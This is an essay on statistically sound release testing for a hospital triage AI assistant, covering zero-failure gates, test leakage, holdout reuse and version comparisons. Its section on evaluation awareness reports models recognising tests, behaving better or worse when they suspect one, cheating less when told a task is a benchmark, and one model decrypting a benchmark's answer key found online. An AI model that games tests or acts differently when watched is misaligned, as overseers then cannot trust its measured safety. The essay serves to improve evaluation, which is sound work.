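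SQC Online's *About Accept-On-Zero (AOZ) Plans* is more critical, pointing out that these plans protect the customer no better than plans that allow some defects but are designed to be equally strict with bad lots. AOZ plans need a smaller sample, but they reject more of the producer's good lots. It adds that some companies like the plans for legal reasons, since they avoid creating evidence that the company knowingly shipped defective items. A software vendor could have the same motive.

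The criticism applies to the triage assistant. Both gates in this table are equally likely to reject a version that fails once in 1,000 tests, but their chances of rejecting a version that fails once in 10,000 are quite different.

| Gate | A version failing 1 in 1,000 passes | A version failing 1 in 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 tests, no failures allowed | 5% | 74% |
| 4,750 tests, one failure allowed | 5% | 92% |

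The larger test with one permitted failure distinguishes the two versions better, but it would be hard to defend if the one failure were a stored case in which a patient describes an overdose and the assistant tells her to rest. A defective bolt in a sample mainly shows that the lot probably contains more, whereas a failed prompt also identifies a particular fault that the vendor can try to reproduce and repair before release. It therefore makes sense to allow no failures on stored cases of known, serious harm, and to allow a few on a random sample used to estimate a rate.

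### When to require a zero-failure gate

The best argument for the gate is that it is easy to understand and leaves little room for bargaining. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update after weighing its testers' unease against good test scores. A vendor with a zero-failure gate can't use a better average score to excuse the overdose case. If a patient has already died after the assistant ignored a particular message, the hospital could hardly justify releasing a version that ignores the same message. A reproducible failure is enough to prove that the version can cause that harm, but no number of clean runs can rule the harm out.

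The gate can also block an improvement. A new version might miss 20 emergencies a year instead of 40 but fail one stored prompt that the old version passed. If the hospital kept the old version for another seven weeks, it would miss about three more emergencies than with the new one. The vendor can reduce that number by repairing the fault quickly, and the hospital can compare the two versions directly before deciding how long to wait.

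A hospital or regulator that requires the gate should fix the test conditions in advance, including the sampling settings, the number of prompts and the number of runs per prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B with 20 combinations of random seed and temperature. The safety verdict on a single answer matched the majority verdict across the 20 for only 92.5% of prompts. A vendor that can choose its settings after seeing the results can keep trying combinations until one passes.

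Retries need a limit for the same reason. The vendor could allow one official run per candidate version and repeat it only after a documented equipment fault, such as a lost connection to the supplier. It should keep the results of every run, including abandoned ones. After fixing a failure, it should rerun the whole suite and add prompts similar to the one that failed, to check that the fix works for more than that one wording.

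Clinicians should review every failure that an automated grader flags, or false alarms will block good versions. This review could bring back the bargaining that the gate is meant to prevent, so reviewers shouldn't know which version they are judging or how urgently the company wants to release it. They can clear an output only if it doesn't meet the written definition of a critical failure. The vendor uses clinician-graded conversations to check whether the grader has changed, and these can also show how many real failures the grader misses.

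The definition of a critical failure also has to be narrow enough for reviewers to apply it consistently. *PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how language models adapt to a user's state, had people check 360 cases against a minimum safety standard. They found 13 failures and disagreed on only one case. High overall agreement is expected when almost all the cases are acceptable, but the reviewers must also have agreed on at least 12 of the 13 failures. "The assistant gives unsafe advice" is too broad for two nurses to apply in the same way, but they could do so with "The patient reports an overdose and the assistant neither directs her to emergency care nor alerts a nurse."

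To find out how often the assistant fails in use, the hospital should ask for a separate test on randomly sampled emergencies. If the vendor tested 4,750 and found at most one critical failure, the hospital could conclude with 95% confidence that this version would miss fewer than one emergency in 1,000, or about 20 a year.

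## Keeping an adversarial test suite informative over many releases

The triage vendor's 1,000 prompts become less informative with each release, as engineers tune the assistant to them, copies leak into training data and models get better at recognising tests. Attackers who adapt to a model's defences also often succeed where stored attacks fail.

### When the prompts leak

A model that saw a test during training may pass it from memory. OpenAI found signs of this in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. For at least some of them, all three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem, and Gemini once did so when given only the problem's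 ID.

A model with internet access can also look up answers during the test. According to The Hans India's *Claude AI Learns to Outsmart Its Own Tests, Raising Fresh Ethics Questions*, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the benchmark, found the encrypted answer key online and decrypted it.

OpenAI recommends putting tests behind passwords and marking them with canary strings, unique phrases that let developers filter a document out of their training data. A canary string works only if developers filter for it. The triage vendor sends every prompt to the supplier's servers each time it runs the suite, so it also needs a contract that stops the supplier from keeping those prompts or training on them.

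### Overfitting without a leak

Developers can also learn about a secret test from its scores. If they use each result to choose the next version, the score can rise without any improvement in real use, which statisticians call adaptive overfitting. A test result is a fair estimate only if the developers chose the version without knowing anything about the test. *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, a machine-learning textbook, advises keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the work. A vendor that releases a new version every seven weeks can't follow this advice, because its work has no end.

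Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how much reusing a test set can inflate measured accuracy. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 measurements and a random label, so no program could predict new labels with more than 50% accuracy. They used half the examples for training and kept the other half for testing, as a holdout set. A simulated analyst picked measurements that seemed to predict the label in both halves, combined 500 of them into one predictor, and tested it on the same holdout set. The predictor's measured accuracy was over 63%.

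Their remedy, a method called Thresholdout, limits what the developer learns from each test. Suppose an outside party holds a sealed set of conversations and the triage vendor wants to check its false-alarm rate:

1. The vendor measures the rate on its own development set, say 20%, and submits the version to the holder.
2. The holder measures the rate on the sealed set. It checks whether the two rates differ by more than a threshold, to which it has added a little random noise.
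3. If the rates are close, the holder returns the vendor's own figure of 20%. The vendor learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If the sealed set gives, say, 29%, the holder returns that figure with some noise added, and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the holder stops answering.

Most answers therefore reveal almost nothing about the sealed set, and the noise hides the effect of any single conversation. The vendor can ask very many questions, as long as few of them expose overfitting. But the method is too coarse for critical failures. Dwork and colleagues used a threshold of four percentage points in their experiment, while the hospital cares about differences of less than a tenth of a point.

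*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduces a simpler method for competitions in which contestants submit many entries and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The method releases a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Suppose the margin is one percentage point and a contestant's best error rate is 10%. An entry with 9.6% errors still shows as 10%, while one with 8.7% shows as 9% because the method also rounds to the nearest point. Starting from 10%, the contestant can see at most ten improvements, even after thousands of entries.

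Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder with an attack that submits random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. The combined entry looks good on an ordinary leaderboard but does no better than chance on new data. The attack produced only a small bias under the Ladder.

However, the Ladder wouldn't work as a release gate because it hides declines. If a new version did worse than the best earlier one, the vendor would still see the earlier version's score.

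SparseValidate, another method from Dwork and colleagues, suits a gate better. The holder answers only "pass" or "fail", and limits both the number of tests and the number of failures. Suppose the holder allows eight tests and retires the set after the second failure. Before the eighth test, the vendor has seen one of eight possible histories, either seven passes or six passes and one failure at any of seven points. However the vendor uses these results, a bad eighth version is at most eight times as likely to pass as it would be on an unused set.

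The holder can compensate with a larger set. The test that allows one failure in 4,750 random emergencies would need about 7,200 to be as strict the eighth time it is used as the first. If the holder also named the failed prompts, the guarantee would be much weaker, because 7,200 prompts contain about 26 million possible pairs of failures.

### Why competitions suffered so little

In practice, reusing a test set has often done less harm than the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) studied 120 competitions on Kaggle. Contestants could repeatedly check their entries against a public leaderboard, but Kaggle decided the final ranking with a separate test set that it used only once. The paper compared the two rankings and found "little evidence of substantial overfitting".

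*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) points to a similar result for ImageNet, a widely used set of labelled photographs. When researchers collected new photographs, the models ranked in nearly the same order as before. Blum and Hardt suggest that this is because people who use a test set only to check whether their latest attempt clearly beats their best one are, in effect, following the Ladder.

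Anyone can train on a published safety suite, whereas contestants in these Kaggle competitions didn't have the correct answers to the test questions. The contestants also knew that a hidden test would decide the prize, so overfitting would hurt them. A vendor that only has to pass the published suite has no such reason to avoid overfitting.

The competition results also concern rankings, which can stay the same even if every score is too high. A hospital needs to know how many emergencies a version will miss, not just whether it is better than another. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that overfitting through reuse is harder when a question has many possible answers, so it may be easier with safety verdicts, which usually have two.

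The evidence from competitions is therefore a good reason to keep a sealed test set after its first use, but it gives little support for relying on a public suite that the vendor has tuned against for years.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records came from tests and which from real conversations. Given one record of each kind, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time, and the weakest 76%. Guessing would give 50%. Within each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

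These figures show what models can do when asked, but some models also mention being tested unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 20% of cases early in its training and 80% later. Counting such remarks can miss many cases, because a model may act on its suspicion without mentioning it, as *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* warns.

Anthropic therefore also checks its models' internal activity for awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the company's results from automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the internal readings linked this awareness to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic didn't report whether the awareness made the model's behaviour better or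 worse, or by how much.

A small experiment suggests how a model's awareness of being tested could distort a comparison between versions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Claude a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark.

| | Cheated without the sentence | Cheated with the sentence |
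|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The measured improvement between the versions was 46 percentage points with the sentence included and 23 points without it. The work took a couple of days and the figures come from a single task, so peralice calls the results tentative.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study that compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations in real use. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 points. Performance seems to depend heavily on what a model thinks the test is for. Models succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly guessed that the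 test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of runs where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately.

Researchers disagree about how much models' awareness of being tested matters in general. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models had a "compliance gap" of more than 1%, which is the difference in how often a model obeys requests depending on whether it thinks the situation is real. It cites another that found little effect when models mentioned the test. But a study by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which Bharadwaj summarises, found that newer open-weight models mention tests more often and that this inflates their measured safety.

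The effect seems to vary by model and by test, so the triage vendor can't apply a standard correction. It could run a sample of its prompts with and without a sentence saying that the prompt is a test. If the results differ, its scores depend partly on whether the model identifies a prompt as a test. Similar results wouldn't rule this out, because the model may have identified the test both times.

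The vendor can also make the prompts more realistic by basing them on messages from real patients. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that models can recognize even a replay of a real conversation as a test if the simulated parts are inconsistent, and that a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. The vendor would therefore have to recheck the prompts with each new model.

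### Faulty prompts

Test suites also contain mistakes. OpenAI audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the audited problems, even though three experts had approved every problem before OpenAI published the set. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular details that a correct solution didn't need. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the problem description didn't mention.

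OpenAI audited problems that its model often failed, so 59.4% is not the error rate for the whole set. It found flaws in about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, and there may be more among those it didn't audit.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Some tests let incomplete solutions pass, which human reviewers considered the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks.

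A triage prompt is simpler than a programming problem, but it can have the same faults. A check that requires the words "call an ambulance" would fail an assistant that correctly alerted a nurse, and one that looks only for the word "emergency" would pass the reply "This is not an emergency."

An overly strict prompt is especially harmful in a zero-failure gate. Suppose five of the 1,000 prompts are faulty, and an otherwise perfect version fails each of them half the time. Its chance of passing is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The vendor would be under pressure to teach the assistant the wrong answers, and a version that had learned them would pass more easily than a better one. An overly lenient prompt is harder to notice because nobody investigates a pass, so the vendor should have clinicians review a random sample of passes too.

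Faulty prompts have one use, which is to help detect leaks. OpenAI first suspected a leak when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. The vendor could keep a few prompts with arbitrary "correct" answers in the suite without counting them toward the release gate. A model that gave those answers would probably have seen the suite.

### Three sets with different jobs

No single set of prompts can guard against old failures, estimate how often the assistant fails and find new weaknesses. The vendor could divide the work like this:

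| Set | Contents | What the vendor sees | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | Every known critical failure, with variations | Everything | It grows with each new failure |
| Sealed | A random sample of real emergencies, held by an outside party | Pass or fail | After eight tests, two failures or a leak |
| Fresh | New attempts by clinicians and security testers to make the assistant fail | Everything, after testing | Every release |

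A release must still pass every test in the permanent set. The vendor will tune against these tests, which is acceptable because they only have to show that old failures haven't returned.

The sealed set has to come from outside the vendor, perhaps from a group of hospitals that removes patients' identifying details. A set used for eight tests would last about a year. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, recommends keeping several test sets and using each old one for development after its round ends. The vendor could do the same with each retired set and learn from the model's failures on it.

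Replacing the sealed set with 7,200 new cases would use more than a third of the hospital's 20,000 emergencies a year, and clinicians would need 240 hours to check them at two minutes each. Several hospitals could pool their cases and clinicians' time, but sharing one set among many vendors creates another risk. If ten vendors use the same supplier's model and compare their results, they learn more about the set than any one of them could alone. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) analyses a similar problem, in which one contestant uses several accounts, and finds that the Ladder then needs a test set whose size grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

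For fresh testing, the vendor should fix the number of hours in advance and bring in some new testers each time. Testers who have worked on ten versions tend to repeat the methods that worked before.

### Changing the prompts and comparing the scores

The vendor should add a prompt to the permanent set whenever it confirms a critical failure, whether a patient or a tester found it. Each addition needs several rewordings and a harmless counterpart. Two clinicians should agree on the correct response before the prompt counts towards the gate.

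The vendor should retire a prompt from the permanent set only if the hospital's triage protocol has changed or the assistant no longer handles that kind of case. A long record of passes is not a reason to retire one, because the fault could return with the next model. Someone outside the release team should decide, and the vendor should keep the retired prompt and the reason on file.

Corrections are riskier, because the vendor usually discovers a faulty prompt when that prompt blocks a release. Clinicians should judge the prompt against the written protocol without seeing the assistant's answer. If they find a fault, the vendor should correct the prompt, look for the same mistake in similar prompts, and rerun the whole permanent set before unblocking the version.

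Every change creates a new edition of the suite, and scores from different editions aren't directly comparable. Suppose the old version had no failures on 1,000 prompts, the vendor adds 50, and the new version fails three of the 1,050. The new version looks worse, but the old one might have failed ten of the new prompts. The vendor should run both versions on the new edition while the supplier still offers the old model. It should also report separately both versions' results on the prompts the two editions share.

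Even then, the comparison can favour the new version. If testers found the 50 additions by attacking the old version, they kept only prompts that made it fail. A new version that is no safer will pass some of them because its weaknesses are different. A fairer comparison would use prompts chosen without regard to how either version responded, such as those in the sealed set. When the holder replaces that set, it should run the outgoing version on both the old set and its replacement. Otherwise, if the replacement contains harder emergencies, the assistant could appear to have got worse when it hasn't.

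## Comparing the new version with the old and reusing earlier evidence

Showing that a new version of the triage assistant is no worse than the old one is often easier than showing how often it will fail with patients. Both versions can be tested on the same cases, so an unusually hard set affects both results.

### Repairs and regressions on the same cases

Suppose the vendor runs both versions on 1,000 recorded conversations that clinicians have graded. A version fails a conversation if it recommends less urgent care than the triage protocol requires, whether or not the failure is critical. The old version fails 20 and the new one fails 15.

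| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 968 | 12 |
| Old version fails | 17 | 3 |

The new version fixes 17 of the old failures but adds 12 regressions. A vendor that gave only the totals would report five fewer failures, although the two versions' results differ on 29 conversations.

The exact McNemar test uses only those 29. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to be a repair as a regression, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 17 to 12, in either direction, is

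p = 2 × [C(29,0) + C(29,1) + … + C(29,12)] / 2²⁹ ≈ 0.46

where C(29,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 29 disagreements. Two equally good versions would therefore produce a gap this large 46% of the time. To get below the usual 5%, the vendor would need a split of at least 21 to 8.

The totals alone aren't enough to calculate this result. If the new version had repaired five conversations and added no regressions, the totals would still be 20 and 15, but p would be 0.06. A larger test of 5,000 conversations in the same proportions (85 repairs and 60 regressions) would bring p just below 0.05.

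Even a significant improvement wouldn't be enough to decide whether to release the new version, because the test gives every failure the same weight. Most of the repairs might involve patients who should have booked an appointment for a rash, while in one of the regressions the assistant might tell a patient who has taken an overdose to rest. A clinician who spent two minutes on each regression could read all 12 in under half an hour.

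The regressions may also be concentrated in one group. Suppose the sample includes 150 patients over 75, who account for nine of the regressions but only two of the repairs. Failures in that group then rise by seven, which raises its failure rate by nearly five percentage points, while failures among everyone else fall by 12.

### How much worse a new version may be

A hospital sometimes has good reason to accept a version that isn't better, for example because the supplier is about to withdraw the old one. It can then use a non-inferiority test, which checks that the new version isn't worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. If D is the new version's success rate minus the old version's, the new version passes when

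D − 1.645 × σ ≥ −ε

where σ is the standard error of D and ε is the margin. The left side is the lowest true difference that the data reasonably allow, at 95% confidence. In the example, D is 0.5 percentage points and σ is about 0.54, so the left side is about −0.4. The new version would pass with a margin of half a point but not with a margin of a quarter of a point.

A vendor can easily get this backwards by releasing a version unless the test finds statistically significant harm. Under that rule, a small or noisy test makes release easier because it rarely finds significant harm. The preprint *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) simulated an update that was slightly worse than the margin allowed in one of 32 groups, with 512 cases per group. The "no significant harm" rule let the update through in 99.7% of trials.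 A rule that required only that the measured decline be within the margin let it through in about 41%, and a non-inferiority test did so in 2.6%.

The first of these rates was so high partly because someone who runs 32 tests for harm usually demands stronger evidence from each, to avoid false alarms. This makes real harm harder to find.

The hospital should set each margin according to how much harm that kind of failure does. It should also get something in return for accepting a margin, such as fewer false alarms or continued support from the supplier. Otherwise it is accepting extra harm for nothing. These margins are invented:

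| Type of failure | Margin | Largest accepted increase in a year | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stored case of known, serious harm | None | None | Every stored case |
| Missed emergencies, all patients | 0.1 points | 20 of 20,000 emergencies | About 18,500 |
| Missed emergencies, patients over 75 | 0.2 points | 8 of 4,000 emergencies | About 4,600 |
| False alarms | 1 point | 9,800 of 980,000 other conversations | About 6,200 |

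The last three case counts come from the approximation n ≈ 6.2 × d/ε², where d is the share of cases on which the versions disagree (0.3% for emergencies and 10% for false alarms). With that many cases, a new version that is exactly as good as the old one has an 80% chance of passing. The hospital has only 20,000 emergencies a year, and testing against a margin of 20 extra misses would use nearly all of them. The margin for older patients is wider only because the hospital has fewer of their cases, which is a poor reason to accept more risk for them. Pooling cases with other hospitals would be better.

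### Requiring every group to pass

Zhang and colleagues propose a procedure in which the new version must pass a non-inferiority test in every group, or "slice", that the vendor named beforehand. If it fails any test, the old version stays in use. The vendor doesn't have to make each test stricter as the number of groups grows, because a version that is too weak in one group can be released only if it passes that group's test, and it has at most a 5% chance of doing so.

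But a good version also has to pass every test, and with many groups it will often fail one by bad luck. This problem can be severe, as the preprint's experiments with real data show. Zhang and colleagues trained small neural networks to read handwritten digits and updated them in a different way in each of two experiments. The tests used only 35 to 37 images per digit and a margin of three percentage points. The procedure kept the old network in every run, even though the proposed new versions in the second experiment averaged 95.4% and 95.7% accuracy, compared with 94.8% for the old network in the first.

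That result was almost inevitable with a sample that small. The test used a worst-case formula whose allowance for chance is √(2 ln 20 / n), or about 41 percentage points for 36 images. To pass, a new version would have had to score about 38 points higher than the old one on every digit. If the two versions scored exactly the same, the vendor would need nearly 6,700 images per digit to pass. Other valid tests can require fewer images by accounting for how rarely the versions disagree, but the preprint doesn't show that anyone could certify a language model this way at a reasonable cost.

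A failed comparison shortly before the supplier withdraws the old model would also leave the triage vendor with no approved version at all.

### Small declines that add up

If each version only has to be non-inferior to the one before it, performance can decline with every release. With a margin of 20 additional missed emergencies a year, seven updates could raise the annual total from 40 to 180 without any update failing the test. Researchers who study updates to medical software call this "bio-creep".

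Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every version with a fixed reference or capping the total decline across all updates. The hospital could use the version it first approved as the reference and allow at most 20 more missed emergencies than that version, however many updates there have been. The vendor should run that version on a large set of cases before the supplier withdraws it. A fixed reference can miss the loss of a recent improvement, so the hospital should also compare each version with the one before it.

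Each new comparison is also another chance for a weak version to pass by luck. To keep the overall chance of a false pass to about 5% over seven updates, the hospital could limit it to 0.7% on each test, which would require roughly three-quarters more cases.

### Labelling only where the versions disagree

Most of the cost of these comparisons is clinicians' time, and much of that time is spent on conversations that can't affect the result. If both versions send a patient to the emergency department, they are both right or both wrong, so the difference between them is zero. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) bases a testing procedure called DISCERN on this fact.

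The difference between two versions' error rates can't exceed the share of cases on which they disagree, so if they disagree on 0.4% of cases, their error rates differ by at most 0.4 percentage points. The procedure therefore starts by running both versions on new cases and counting disagreements, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. If the share of disagreements is reliably below the allowed margin, the new version passes. Otherwise, people judge a random sample of the disagreements until the result is clear. The statistical method allows for repeated checking, so the vendor can look at the results as often as it likes and stop early.

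Suppose two versions of the triage assistant read 100,000 recorded messages and disagree about whether to escalate 800 of them. At two minutes each, clinicians would need about 27 hours to judge the 800, compared with more than 3,300 hours for all 100,000. They also wouldn't have to find the emergencies first. But some of the other 99,200 messages may describe emergencies that both versions missed, so the comparison doesn't measure how safe either version is by itself.

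Balachandran tested the procedure on 785 pairs of old and new versions, 715 of them simple classifiers and 70 fine-tuned language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. With a margin of one percentage point, 56% of the harmless updates passed without any labels. Harmless updates with more disagreement between the two versions needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when the same method labelled every case. The procedure raised an alarm in 651 of 660 test runs in which the update had lowered accuracy by at least two points, and it never raised one for an update that was no worse.

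The harmless updates in the main tests were much smaller changes than switching to a new foundation model. They included retraining with a different random seed and storing the weights with less precision. The typical pair of versions disagreed on fewer than one case in 1,000, but some of the fine-tuned language models disagreed on as many as 31% of cases. The triage assistant's new versions will probably also disagree too often to pass without labels.

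The method also requires the result to depend only on a definite answer, such as the level of care. It doesn't cover open-ended text that someone has to judge, so the vendor couldn't use it to compare how clearly two versions explain their advice. Long conversations are a problem too, as they are in shadow deployment. The vendor must also choose which cases to label without knowing how they turned out, because adding every conversation that led to a complaint, for example, would bias the estimate.

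A preprint by Balachandran, an independent researcher, also shows how to divide a total error allowance among an endless series of updates. This limits the chance of a wrong verdict, but declines that are each within the margin can still add up.

### The choice of judge

When the vendor compares open-ended answers, it will usually rely on a language model to grade them. *SURE*, a paper by Han, Jung and Lee listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, examines how much the choice of judge affects a release decision. Its procedure runs two versions on a fixed safety suite, grades the answers by a declared policy, and applies an exact paired test. The outcome is to release the update, block it or escalate the decision. A short record lists the paired counts and the assumptions about the judge.

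The study compared ten pairs of models under 12 policies that each used a single judge. The update failed in 56 of the 120 combinations. The choice of paired test hardly mattered, since switching to another one changed the outcome in only one of 96 comparisons. The number of judges that blocked an update ranged from none of the 12 for one pair to 11 for another. Part of that range is presumably because some updates were worse than others.

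Five people also graded 300 cases without seeing the judges' verdicts, and they agreed well with each other. Han and colleagues used these grades as a reference to identify judges that gave stable results but little information about safety. With a judge that approves almost everything, for example, the vendor would see few regressions and a consistent score from one release to the next, and might find both reassuring.

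### Updates chosen on the data that test them

The McNemar test assumes that the vendor chose the two versions before seeing the results. If the vendor picks the best of 30 wordings of the system instructions on the same 1,000 conversations, the test will make that wording look better than it is.

Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, a single-author preprint, proposes a way to choose and judge an update with the same labelled data. The procedure has five steps:

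1. Divide the labelled cases into three parts.
2. Choose the best candidate on two parts and compare it with the current model on the third.
3. Repeat this until each part has served once as the test, and pool the results.
4. Resample the pooled results 20,000 times to see how much the measured gain varies by chance.
5. Accept an update only if the gain is above 0.005 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in at least 95% of the resamples.

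If the update passes, the final candidate is chosen again on all three parts. Sunaryono then checked each accepted update on separate data and counted it as a "false improvement" if it did no better than the old model. The study covered five collections, with 76 real datasets or clinical tasks and 1,400 synthetic ones. When any update that improved the score was accepted, 12.5% to 25.6% of accepted updates were false improvements, compared with at most 1.7% under BRIDGE.

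McNemar's test did poorly when the same data were used to choose and judge the update. On the synthetic tasks, 34.8% of the updates that passed were false improvements. The share was still 26.0% when separate parts of the data were used, so reuse can't be the whole explanation. The test compares accuracy, whereas the study's measure also depends on which kinds of error a model makes.

BRIDGE also rejects many good updates. Per 100 decisions on 11 datasets that Sunaryono hadn't used to develop the method, it accepted 24.9 updates with a worthwhile gain, while the simple rule accepted 59.5.

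The clinical evaluation used existing records for 12 tasks from six sources, including mammography, intensive care and national health surveys. None of the 1,199 updates that BRIDGE accepted was a false improvement, compared with 20% under the simple rule. That result is weaker than it looks:

- The difference was not statistically significant across the six sources (p = 0.17), and all the false improvements came from two sets of surveys.
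- Sunaryono ran this evaluation after an earlier one on the same tasks, with a different measure, had failed the study's own criterion.
- The old models weren't set up for the clinical goal, so part of the gain came from correcting their decision thresholds.
- When the measure was balanced accuracy, the simple rule already had almost no false improvements, so BRIDGE had nothing to add.

For every 1,000 patients, the accepted updates correctly flagged about 91 more and wrongly flagged 197 more, raising the total flagged from 98 to 386. This counted as an improvement because the measure gave one correctly flagged patient the same weight as four false alarms, but a clinic without the staff to see the extra patients might disagree.

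The study covers models that predict from tables of data, not language models, so its rates may not hold for the triage assistant.

### What the old version's safe record is worth

All of these comparisons use new tests, but the hospital also has the record of the old version's 134,000 real conversations. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, ask how such a record can be used as evidence for a replacement that people believe is better. They note that engineers have long used older systems' failure histories this way, typically for mechanical equipment, and that this is harder with software.

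Littlewood and colleagues use a conservative Bayesian method, in which an assessor starts with stated beliefs and revises them as test results arrive. They say the method needs only minimal prior knowledge and guarantees that the assessment errs on the side of caution.

As an invented example, suppose clinicians have checked the old triage assistant's conversations against hospital records and found no critical failures, which makes the hospital 95% sure that the old version fails at most 22 times in a million conversations. Suppose the hospital is also 90% sure that the new version is no worse. Even in the worst case, where these two claims are never both wrong, it can be at least 85% sure (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) that the new version also fails at most 22 times in a million.

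The new version then handles 3,000 randomly chosen conversations without a critical failure. For the remaining 15%, a conservative assessor assumes the least favourable failure rate, which is about one in 2,700. A much higher rate would probably have caused a failure in the tests, and a much lower one would result in less harm. Under this assumption, the hospital should expect at most about 43 critical failures a year.

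Someone who ignored the old version and initially treated every failure rate as equally likely would expect about 333, so the old record is valuable. But if the hospital were only 50% sure that the new version was no worse, the figure would rise from 43 to about 131. That doubt can't be removed by collecting more data on the old version.

Treating the old version's possible failure rates as if they were the new version's can be too optimistic, even if the new version is certainly better. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the old version has a fault that causes one failure in 100 conversations, and that it otherwise fails once in 100,000. The update leaves any such fault in place but reduces its effect to one failure in 1,000. The new version then passes 1,000 random tests.

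The update made the fault less harmful but also harder to find, so with the old version's rates, the hospital would conclude that the fault is almost certainly absent and expect about 10 failures a year. With the correct rates, it would expect about 49.

### Whether AI updates meet the assumptions

Littlewood and colleagues' method applies to a new system that is similar to the old one and thought to be better. In conventional software, an assessor might believe the new version is better because engineers corrected a known fault and a change impact analysis found nothing else affected. The triage vendor has no such analysis for a new foundation model. A supplier's claim that the model is more capable is weak evidence that it misses fewer emergencies, since a model can become more capable and still behave worse.

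The calculation for the hospital also assumes that the record of the old version's failures is complete and that patients still describe the same kinds of problem. The hospital can check what patients describe fairly easily, but to complete the record it would have to link the vendor's logs to its own patient records.

The tests may not be independent either. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) accepts the past behaviour of similar software as evidence, but examines whether reliability claims are too optimistic when they assume independent tests. The triage vendor should be wary of that assumption if several of its 3,000 conversations come from the same patient.

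An update to part of the system comes closer to meeting these conditions. If the vendor keeps the same weights and only adds a second way to alert a nurse, it has reason to think the new system is similar to the old one and better. The old record then deserves considerable weight, although the vendor should still test the new alert.

### Testing again after a failure

In their 1997 paper *Some Conservative Stopping Rules for the Operational Testing of Safety-Critical Software*, Bev Littlewood and David Wright asked how much failure-free testing a program needs after it has failed a test and engineers have repaired it.

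One answer is to treat the repaired program as new and repeat the original test, which discards the earlier failure along with the earlier successes. Suppose the triage vendor wants to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one emergency in 1,000 leads to a critical failure. It needs to test about 3,000 random emergencies without a failure, or about 4,750 with one. The assistant fails the 500th test, and the vendor edits the system instructions to fix the problem.

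If the vendor starts again, it needs 3,000 clean tests. But if the edit made no real difference, the earlier failure still counts, and the vendor needs another 4,250. Starting again requires fewer tests whenever the failure comes in the first 1,750. A cautious vendor would use whichever rule requires more testing, unless it had good evidence that the repair worked beyond the case that failed.

Both calculations assume that the tests resemble real use and that the repair didn't make anything worse. The second assumption is doubtful because an edit to the instructions can affect how the assistant responds to every patient. If the vendor repairs the fault by switching to new weights, it can't assume that any of the 499 earlier successes still apply.

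### Claims about the training method

Evidence could also carry over at the level of the method that produced the model. Choi and colleagues, in a preprint, argue that developers who retrain a model regularly should make claims about its "recipe" and not just about one trained version. A recipe includes the starting model, the training data, the procedure and settings, the software, and a rule for which sources of chance may vary. The claim is that a new run will miss a required score no more often than a stated tolerance:

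Pr(score < τ) ≤ ε

where τ is the required score and ε the tolerance. They propose "recipe cards" that report how many times the developer ran the recipe, including any runs it discarded, and how many runs fell short. The card also gives an upper bound on the failure rate and names the people who chose the required score and the tolerance.

Developers don't publish this information. Choi and colleagues surveyed the documentation of 300 fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face, and none reported how often training failed. Three gave results from more than one run. Two stated that the released model was the best of three runs, but a customer can infer little from that about the model a fourth run would produce.

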